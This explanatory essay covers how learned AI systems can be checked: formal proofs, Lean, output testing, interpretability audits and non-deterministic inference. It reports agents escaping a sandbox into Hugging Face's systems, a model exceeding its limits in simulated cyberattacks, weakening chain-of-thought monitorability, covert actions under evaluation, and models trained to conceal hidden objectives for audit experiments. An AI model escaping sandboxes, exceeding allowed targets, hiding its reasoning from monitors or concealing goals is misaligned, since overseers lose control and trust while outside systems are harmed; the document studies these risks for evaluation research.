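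Local robustness is a poor substitute. A sorter that labels every letter "not urgent" is perfectly robust, because changing a letter never changes its label. Robustness can also be the wrong requirement. "We have now found somewhere to stay" and "We have not found somewhere to stay" differ by one character but should get different labels. Local robustness also covers only small changes, so it doesn't ensure consistent labels for two letters about the same eviction, which may share hardly any words.

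One set of problems in the 2026 competition, safeNLP, is meant to get around this. Its developers take a sentence, such as a medical question to a chatbot, and generate variants that are supposed to mean the same thing. A model turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the developers draw the smallest box in this 30-dimensional space that contains all the variants. A verifier then tries to prove that a separate, small network gives every point in the box the right label.

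This is a real proof, but only about the small network and the box. The box may exclude other ways of asking the same question and include sentences with a different meaning. A language model wrote some of the variants, so whether they preserve the meaning depends on an unverified system. The proof also doesn't cover the model that turns sentences into numbers.

Skipping the geometry and checking all letters up to some length doesn't work for a verifier that can only query the model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that, in the worst case, such a verifier has to try every sequence of tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives nearly 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. The paper concludes that verification is practical only when people can describe the set of inputs by a compact rule, and "urgent" has no such rule.

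Some useful properties of a letter-sorting system can still be proved. In the department's simpler message tool, adding a phrase with a positive weight can never lower the probability of urgency, and anyone can confirm this from the formula. An office could also write ordinary code that moves any letter to the front of the queue after five days. If staff can open letters faster than they arrive, this limits the wait for every letter, however badly the model performs. The limit reduces the harm when the model misses an emergency, though it does not show that the model recognises emergencies.

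### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend guarantees to much more capable systems. They argue that tests cannot justify high confidence, because failures can remain after extensive testing and because the inputs in real use may differ from those in the tests. Their proposal has three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what its designers are uncertain about.
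- A safety specification describes, in terms of the world model, which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The guarantee is always relative to the world model. In a simple example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, so a proof about n steps supports a probability of only (1 − ε)^n that the system is safe in reality. If ε is one in a thousand, that probability is about 37 percent for a proof covering 1,000 steps.

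How demanding this is depends on the task. For translating a program from one language to another, the specification is mainly that the new program behaves like the old one, and the world model covers the possible inputs and what attackers can do. For a system that diagnoses diseases, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a model of the human body and of the environmental factors that contribute to disease. They also acknowledge that it would be hard to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

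Critics focus on the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* claims that the biology some proposals require would take about a thousand years of progress. The speaker welcomes formally verified software but does not see it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

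Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. The point about explicit assumptions is good, but it supports careful modelling more than guarantees. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker, because people cannot inspect an accurate model hidden in billions of weights or use it in a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable.

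The disagreement is smaller for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, the machine needs to compare sequences with the list reliably, and ordinary software verification could cover most of that comparison. If the phrase includes anything that would make people ill, the critics are right about the biology.

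Another suggestion is to replace the learned model with code extracted from it. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of the approach, describes a tool that studies a trained network and writes out the algorithm it learned in Python. In a toy example, the researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data. The proof was possible because addition has an exact definition. Code extracted from a letter sorter might be much easier to read than its weights, but there would still be no definition of urgency to check it against.

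### Checking the output instead of its producer

For some tasks, nobody needs to verify the system. If a program factors 8,051 into 83 and 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, whether or not the program is reliable. This works whenever there is a sound checker, one that never accepts a wrong answer.

Mathematical proofs are the most important example. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check it. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems can write proofs for a computer to check. A language model may invent steps or misremember theorems, but Lean rejects any proof in which a step does not follow.

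On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely from an unreleased model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports.

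One day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, some of which needed repairs to their proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. To judge those, readers need to know how often the model gets things wrong, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems it failed to solve. The model's failures on other problems don't affect the validity of a proof that Lean has checked.

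A Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who writes "a − b = 0" to mean that a and b are equal has written only that a is no larger than b. Lean would accept a correct proof of that weaker statement, and only a person who compares it with the intended claim would notice the difference.

In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the result may well be correct, but the Lean check gives no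 assurance about the written proof, which mathematicians were trying to follow.

In the neural network competition, too, a tool that claims a property is false must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. This check matters more as AI systems write the tools. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, is largely the work of Anthropic's Claude Code, but the organisers can check its counterexamples without trusting its code. Tools do not yet have to supply comparable evidence when they claim a property is true. Ladner and colleagues name requiring checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

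The same approach could let people use code from a language model without trusting the model, as long as they can specify exactly what the code must do and a verifier can check the code against that specification. For the letter sorter, no program can confirm that "urgent" was the right label. Even a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the label would not show that the label was right. Someone has to read the letters, or a sample of them, and compare the model's labels with their own.

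## Why testing outputs becomes the main check

Comparing a letter sorter's labels with a reader's own is a way of testing outputs, also called output-based evaluation. The usual argument for relying on it with learned systems works by ruling out the alternatives:

1. People use machine learning where nobody has a complete specification, so proofs cover only fragments of what they want.
2. Source code shows how developers trained a model, but not the rule it learned.
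3. Anyone with access can read a model's weights, but nobody understands them well enough to predict its behaviour in general.
4. A sound development process is weak evidence that a particular product is good.

If all four premises are true, the system's behaviour is the main evidence left. This kind of argument can show that testing is better than the alternatives, but not that it is good enough. Each premise also faces a serious objection.

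### Proofs about fragments

The parts that people can specify may be the ones they care about most. Kroll and colleagues point out that some policies translate easily into exact properties. For example, an employer may want software that records applicants' gender for statistics but ignores it when deciding whom to interview. If the decision code never receives the gender field, changing that field cannot change the decision, however complicated the model is. A general duty not to discriminate is much harder to translate. A model that never receives the field might still respond to the name of a women's college, so the employer has to compare the decisions for men and women to find out.

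Developers can also specify what a system must be unable to do. They often run AI agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that is supposed to keep the agents away from other systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a secure test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, as Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing alone is not enough. The company has added more barriers between its models and the internet, and its strongest models try to get past them as a test. "No agent can reach the internet" is a far more exact requirement than "flag the urgent letters", but OpenAI still relies on tests to find out whether it holds.

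The premise is also false for some uses of machine learning, such as writing proofs for Lean to check, because the specification there is complete. It does hold for tasks like sorting letters.

### What the source code shows

Static analysis means examining code without running it. According to Kroll and colleagues, it can establish what kind of data a program takes in, what kind of output it can produce and where its behaviour changes. Someone who reads the tax program sees the comparison with 10,000 and knows to test incomes just below and above that amount. Some programming languages rule out whole classes of mistakes, including the one behind Heartbleed.

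Static analysis also misses behavior that depends on a program's surroundings. Programs that draw random samples often use the time of day as a starting value, so their output depends on when someone runs them. The same line of code can do different things with different versions of a dependency.

Learned models have a more basic problem, because reading their training code doesn't show how they will behave. Suppose someone swaps the labels in a letter sorter's training data, so that every urgent letter is marked "not urgent" and every other letter "urgent". The new model will send emergencies to the back of the queue, even though the training code hasn't changed.

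But a model is only one part of a system, and the rest is ordinary code. In the message tool at the Department for Work and Pensions, for example, ordinary code has to search each message for phrases. If that code ignored everything after the first thousand characters, a reviewer could notice without knowing anything about the weights. The bug that made Claude Code repeatedly delete the model's reasoning was also in ordinary code, although several reviews missed it. Static analysis is therefore still worth doing, but it reveals little about the learned rule.

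### The choices behind a system

Kroll, who led the work on *Accountable Algorithms*, later argued that critics of opaque systems focus too much on their inner workings. *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) considers it a category error to call a system a pure black box, because people chose its purpose and data and decided it was good enough to use. A reviewer can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why they believe the system works. In safety-critical fields, developers answer such questions in an assurance case, a document that should convince a sceptical expert.

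This kind of review can find faults in a model that scores well. In Kroll's example, a lender's model learns to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. Clothes may correlate with income, but they don't make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers can dress up. A reviewer who learns that the model uses clothing should reject it even if its predictions have been accurate so far.

Knowing how people made a system can also reveal faults that tests miss. The staff who labelled messages for the department's tool flagged as urgent only those with particular key words, and the test messages came from the same collection. If the tool misses an urgent message without those words, the test counts the miss as correct. Someone who knows how the staff labelled the messages can predict this problem.

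Kroll argues that people have to measure a system's inputs, outputs and effects rather than rely on design records alone, because those who need the records usually can't get them and designers find it hard to foresee how a system will interact with the world.

One of his examples is COMPAS, a system that rates how likely an arrested person is to be arrested again and informs bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. This disparity follows mathematically from the difference in arrest rates between the two groups and the reasonable-sounding design requirement that a given score should mean the same risk for everyone.

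Suppose that "high" means a 60 percent chance of another arrest and "low" a 20 percent chance in both groups. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other are rated "high", the overall rates of re-arrest are 44 and 36 percent. Among people who are not arrested again, 43 percent of the first group were rated "high", compared with 25 percent of the second. Someone could have worked out this disparity from the design, but Kroll notes that nobody had observed it until ProPublica examined the results.

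Kroll is right that choosing an opaque model is a decision that someone should have to justify, but nobody can predict from that justification which letters the model will get wrong.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Much of their work studies activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it turns a particular input into an output. If researchers understood these well enough, they could predict how a model would behave on untested inputs.

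The best-known evidence that this might work is an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2025, called an auditing game. Researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. This objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) explains that the researchers gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that reward models score recipes higher for including chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. Further training taught the model to conceal all this.

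The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model through an API did not. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data. The other team had neither the data nor the weights, so the result does not show how much the weights contributed. Searching the training data is also closer to examining how developers made a model than to understanding its internal calculations.

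Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Both the interpretability tools and the training-data search were important. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model's outputs.

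Methods that examine a model's internals have had mixed results when compared with methods that use only inputs and outputs. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The trained model matched or beat the best method that used only inputs and outputs on two of three tasks that involved uncovering a model's secrets. Some of its gains were modest, such as 59 percent accuracy compared with 52 percent.

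*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison using 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the target. Tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one group of models but made almost no difference on others.

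*Diff Mining* instead compares the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens before and after extra training. For the model in Anthropic's game, the tokens that stood out included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that featured in another of the false beliefs) and "AI". The method requires a copy of the model from before the extra training, and it still compares outputs, although in more detail than a user normally sees.

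In all these experiments, researchers had planted something for the investigators to find. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) study behaviour that nobody planted. For example, they asked Google's Gemma model to explain a script containing a function with two inputs, named "max" and "min". The names misled Gemma, which gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 answers. After they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30.

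Karvonen and colleagues then had AI agents predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. The researchers repeated the test with two target models and with agents from three companies, and had an AI model search overnight for better ways to use the tools. The tools' reports usually included both the feature in question and the behaviour, but rarely indicated that one caused the other.

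Karvonen and colleagues tested only three interpretability tools, and they excluded methods that alter activations because those come close to running the experiment itself. But their task was to predict behaviour, so it bears directly on the premise that nobody can yet do this in general. They also point out that anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens.

### Reading the model's reasoning

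Many language models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer or between actions. It is much easier to read than the model's weights, but it is also an output, so reading it extends output-based evaluation more than it replaces it.

A model's reasoning can reveal things that the final result does not. The UK's AI Security Institute gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks with limits on which systems it could attack. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra went beyond those limits and completed a simulated attack on outside targets in 29.2 percent of runs. Astra often acknowledged the limits in its reasoning before exceeding them, so it had not simply misread the task in those cases. It did this much less often when researchers told it explicitly that anything not listed was off limits.

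This source of evidence may be getting weaker. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. When researchers asked models to alter their reasoning in particular ways, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases in one range of lengths, compared with 16.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express adds that some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. In those cases, a monitor can examine only the actions.

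OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* gives reasons to interpret this cautiously. The findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Bensinger also reports that Astra can't yet consistently hide its methods on more complicated problems. But the trend has continued, with OpenAI finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi.

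Developers can choose to keep a model's reasoning readable, so Kroll's point about choices applies here too. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the idea further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Keeping reasoning readable would preserve useful evidence, although that reasoning may not accurately describe what produced an answer.

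### What a good track record shows

Suppose a company has delivered ten letter sorters, and all ten met their customers' standards. A new customer wants to know how likely the eleventh is to do the same.

Littlewood and Strigini answer this kind of question by treating each product as an independent trial with the same unknown probability of success, p. Someone who starts from ignorance considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally plausible. The probability of n successes in a row is pⁿ, so after seeing them, this person gives each value of p a weight proportional to pⁿ. The expected chance that the next product succeeds is the weighted average of p:

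∫pⁿ⁺¹ dp / ∫pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2), where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

For n = 10, this is 11/12, or about 92 percent. The customer should expect a one-in-twelve chance that the new sorter falls short. To reach 99.9 percent, the company would need 998 successes in a row.

But customers rarely start from complete ignorance. Suppose the customer is already 99 percent confident in the company, as if it had seen 98 earlier successes. Ten more successes raise its confidence to only 99.1 percent, so nearly all of that confidence comes from the original belief. Littlewood and Strigini don't think such strong beliefs are usually justified, because people have often had little evidence for their bold claims about software development methods.

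They also think the calculation itself is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are. The problem is at least as bad for learned models, because new training data can change a model's behaviour even if the developers follow the same procedure. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but then held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

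A better defence of process evidence is that people can combine it with tests. OpenAI now uses safety cases, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines as assessable arguments that show how developers have reduced risks to an appropriate level. Littlewood and Strigini agree that a good process and a long test without failures are more convincing together, but conclude that combining them does not add dramatically to confidence when the required reliability is very high.

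The combination helps less when the remaining failures are rarer. Suppose there is an 11/12 chance that the new sorter never forwards a letter to the wrong office, and a 1/12 chance that it misdirects one in every 100 letters. If it handles 300 test letters without this mistake, the chance that it is free of the fault rises from 92 to 99.6 percent. If a faulty sorter makes the mistake only once in 1,000 letters, the same test raises the chance to just 93.7 percent.

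Evidence of a bad process can be much stronger than evidence of a good one. If a customer discovers that the developers tested a model on the same letters they used to train it, the customer has good reason to disregard the score, however good the company's record is.

### Main, but not only

Tests can mislead because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training the model o3 to reason about a set of rules before acting. Its rate of covert actions, in which it deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. OpenAI warns that models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may have affected the results. If o3 behaved better only because the situation looked like a test, the 0.4 percent figure is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI adds that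 its results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. In this case, researchers need evidence beyond the model's actions to know what the test measured.

When nobody can fully specify a job, the main evidence of how well a learned system does it is the system's behaviour on that job, because everything else bears on the question only indirectly. Other evidence can still overrule a good score. The message tool's score should carry less weight once people know how staff made the labels, and o3's score would carry less if its reasoning showed that it had recognised the test. For a property that people can state exactly and prove, such as a limit on how long any letter waits, the proof is better evidence than any number of tests.

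## Non-determinism and what it changes

A language model given the same letter twice may answer "urgent" the first time and "not urgent" the second. A tester who stopped after the first run would record a correct answer and miss the error. A model that always gave the same answer would be nearly as hard to check, though people sometimes attribute the whole difficulty of checking AI systems to this variation.

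Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, define a process as non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs. A stochastic process is a non-deterministic one whose outcomes people can reason about using probability theory. Rolling a fair die is stochastic, because each number has a one-in-six chance. A website that may show different text on Monday and Tuesday is non-deterministic but not stochastic, because nobody has a probability distribution for what its owner will write.

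Both definitions depend on what counts as an input. Programs usually get their "random" numbers from a formula that starts with a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. A program that shuffles a list is non-deterministic if only the list counts as an input, but deterministic if the seed does too.

### Random training

Training a neural network usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same code and data can produce many different models. Cooper and colleagues imagine a lender that trains credit-scoring models on different random subsets of its data. Each model gives an applicant a slightly different score, so the applicant has a distribution of possible scores. If two applicants' distributions overlap, some models may rate them differently while others rate them the same. There is no true credit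 score to show which models are right.

Some of these differences remain even when the seed is fixed. PyTorch, a popular library for training neural networks, selects the fastest method for each calculation during a run, and its selections can vary. Cooper and colleagues describe an experiment in which Qian and colleagues trained models repeatedly with the same procedure, data and seed. Measures of the models' fairness varied by up to 12.6 percent. In some cases one model met a US legal threshold for fairness and another failed it. PyTorch has a deterministic mode that removes such differences where possible, but it makes training much slower.

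After training, the lender picks one model, which gives an applicant the same score every time. A tester can measure that model's error rate but learns little from it about the training procedure, which could have produced a model with different errors. A lender that retrains its model therefore has to test it again, even if the code and data are unchanged.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Software converts the logits into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

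p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator can choose. Suppose a model has to rate a letter's urgency as "high", "medium" or "low", and these tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability of "high" is 7.39/11.11, or 66.5 percent. Other temperatures give different probabilities:

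| Temperature | "high" | "medium" | "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Lower temperatures favour the most probable token. The formula does not work for T = 0, so by convention a temperature of zero means that the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, two runs on this letter would give different ratings about 49 percent of the time. This variation is stochastic in the strict sense, because the software computes the probabilities and is designed to sample from them.

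### Why greedy decoding still varies

Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time but often doesn't, and the reason starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers that aren't whole in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

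*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives a more extreme example. Adding the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders produces 102 different results.

A language model's calculations consist largely of long sums, and a computer can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Most models run on GPUs, chips that divide a calculation among many cores. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that, in text generation, the order varies with which core finishes first. The kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on the chip, normally add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on this. For example, a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

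According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is the changing load on the server. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, which is usually larger when the server is busy. If the batch is large, each core can calculate a whole sum for one request. If the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split a sum across several cores and combine the results. In the three-digit example, one core working from left to right gets 1,000. If a second core adds the two 4s separately, the combined result is 1,010. The same letter can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy and when it is quiet.

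The server is deterministic if its input includes everyone's requests, but each user knows only their own, so the answers are non-deterministic from a user's point of view. A user could count how often each answer appears, but those frequencies might not hold the next day, when the server has a different load. This is why Cooper and colleagues separate stochasticity from other non-determinism.

Differences this small matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. Greedy decoding picked a different word each time, and everything after that word could then differ too.

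*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how token probabilities in four models changed when other requests ran at the same time. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. Rounding therefore has the most effect when no token is much more likely than the others. It also affects sampling at higher temperatures, because it changes the probabilities the software samples from.

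### How much the answers differ

Yuan and colleagues tested four models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, in 12 settings that combined two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They always used greedy decoding. The models calculated in BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

The table gives the standard deviations of results across the 12 settings, a measure of how far they typically were from their average. AIME'24 has 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems.

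| Model | Accuracy on AIME'24 (percentage points) | Accuracy on MATH500 (percentage points) | Answer length on AIME'24 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 |

The two DeepSeek models write out long chains of thought, which gives near-ties more opportunities to change the answer. The figure of 9.15 points is less striking than it looks, because each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points and the spread on the larger test is about one point. Yuan and colleagues also deliberately changed the hardware, so a company that always uses the same machines might see less variation. But a one-point spread can still reverse the order of two models with similar scores. The differences in length are large relative to the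 limit of 32,768 tokens per answer.

When Yuan and colleagues switched to FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant digits, the spread in accuracy on AIME'24 practically disappeared. The order of addition still affected the results, but the errors were so small that they rarely changed which token ranked first. FP32 doubles the memory and time required, so Yuan and colleagues also built a system that stores weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It was nearly as stable as full FP32 and used 34 percent less memory.

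Thinking Machines Lab instead used kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, which it calls batch-invariant. To test them, it gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. With ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. These answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

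The new kernels were slower. In a test with a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with its ordinary kernels. It took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. Thinking Machines Lab had done little to optimise the speed, so the eventual slowdown will probably be smaller. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode, built on this work, for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

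Cooper and colleagues argued in 2022 that machine learning needs stochasticity but not the non-determinism that comes from hardware and software. The batch-invariant kernels support that view for text generation, at least for operators who can accept slower answers.

### Agents in changing surroundings

Better kernels help less with agents, because much of what an agent reads comes from outside the model. An agent that checks a sender's file before deciding how urgent a letter is may judge the same letter differently after a member of staff adds a note to the file. Search results may also change order, or a web page may fail to load. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) add in *Stochastic CHAOS* that companies can replace a model without changing its name, so a user may not know which version produced an answer.

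*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measures how much the scores of programming agents vary between runs. It uses 60,000 attempts, collected by running each agent ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of programming tasks from real projects. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero. Many papers claim improvements of two or three points from a single run, and some of those may be luck.

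Evaluators who run a system several times on the same task can also choose whether to require at least one success or success every time. The first standard suits a programmer who can check each attempt and try again, while the second suits an office that sends each letter through its sorter only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* finds that the choice between these standards can change an agent's score by as much as 24.9 points.

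*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports three runs per model on a task about reimbursing expenses. A Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A model called Doubao scored 0.10 all three times. Doubao had the more reproducible score on this task, but only because it failed every time.

An agent's score can stay the same across runs even when its behaviour changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a scoring method may give the same mark to very different sequences of actions. For example, a letter-sorting agent may return "urgent" in all five runs but forward a medical history to the wrong office in one of them.

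### A fair lottery and a repeatable network

Non-determinism can be separate from opacity, unpredictability and a missing specification, although they often occur together and people tend to treat them as one problem. A lottery shows this. Suppose a housing office has one flat and three applicants. A program picks one applicant at random for the top of the waiting list, then picks one of the other two at random for second place. Each of the six possible orders has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. With n applicants, each order has a probability of 1/n!.

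The office therefore has an exact specification, that every order must be equally likely, and a proof that the program meets it. The proof assumes only that the random numbers are fair. The program has to be non-deterministic to be a lottery, although a program that put Ada first every time would be easier to reproduce.

A slightly different program is unfair. It goes down the list and swaps each person with someone chosen at random from the whole list, possibly themselves. Three swaps with three choices each give 27 equally likely sequences, which can't be divided evenly among the six possible orders. If the list starts as Ada, Ben, Cem, then Ben gets the flat 10 times in 27 (37.0 percent) and Cem only 8 times in 27 (29.6 percent). One draw can't reveal this, because a fair lottery could have produced the same result. A tester would probably need hundreds of draws to notice the problem,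 but someone trying to prove that the program is fair will find it quickly.

Suppose the Department for Work and Pensions ran its letter scanner without random sampling and with the order of every addition fixed. The scanner would give the same letter the same result every time, so repeating a run would reveal nothing new, and if it missed an eviction letter once, it would always miss that letter. It would still have no exact specification, and its weights would be no easier to interpret.

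Other systems combine these properties differently:

| System | Same output every time | Exact specification | People can follow how it works | People can predict the output without running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair lottery program | No | Yes | Yes | Only the odds |
| Letter scanner with fixed arithmetic | Yes | No | No | Not reliably |
| Message tool with a weight for each phrase | Yes | No | Yes | Often |
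| Tax program whose owner keeps the code secret | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, from the tax code |
| Cryptographic hash function | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. Its formula is public and contains no randomness, but the only known way to find the string for a new file is to do the whole calculation.

Confusing these properties can lead people to fix the wrong thing. For example, if an office responds to complaints about missed emergencies by making its letter sorter deterministic, the sorter will classify identical letters the same way every time, but it will still miss emergencies.

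### Reproducibility, correctness and the case for measuring variation

Reproducibility is still useful. A developer who can reproduce a wrong label can change one thing at a time until the cause becomes clear. An office that handles an appeal can run the same letter again to confirm that the system produced the disputed label. But reproducing a label doesn't show whether it was right. Variation also doesn't necessarily mean error. The 992 Feynman answers and the other eight all gave a correct birthplace, because Queens is part of New York City.

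Greedy decoding can hide how close a model was to giving a different answer. Suppose a model gives "not urgent" a probability of 52 percent and "urgent" 48 percent for a letter about an eviction. Greedy decoding returns "not urgent" every time, and a tester may mistake this consistency for confidence. Repeated sampling would show that the model was almost evenly split, and the office could send such letters to a member of staff. For a one-word answer, software can read the two probabilities directly. Fu and colleagues similarly suggest using the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how sensitive an answer is to rounding. A long answer or a series of actions has too many possible versions to list with their probabilities, so testers have to repeat the run.

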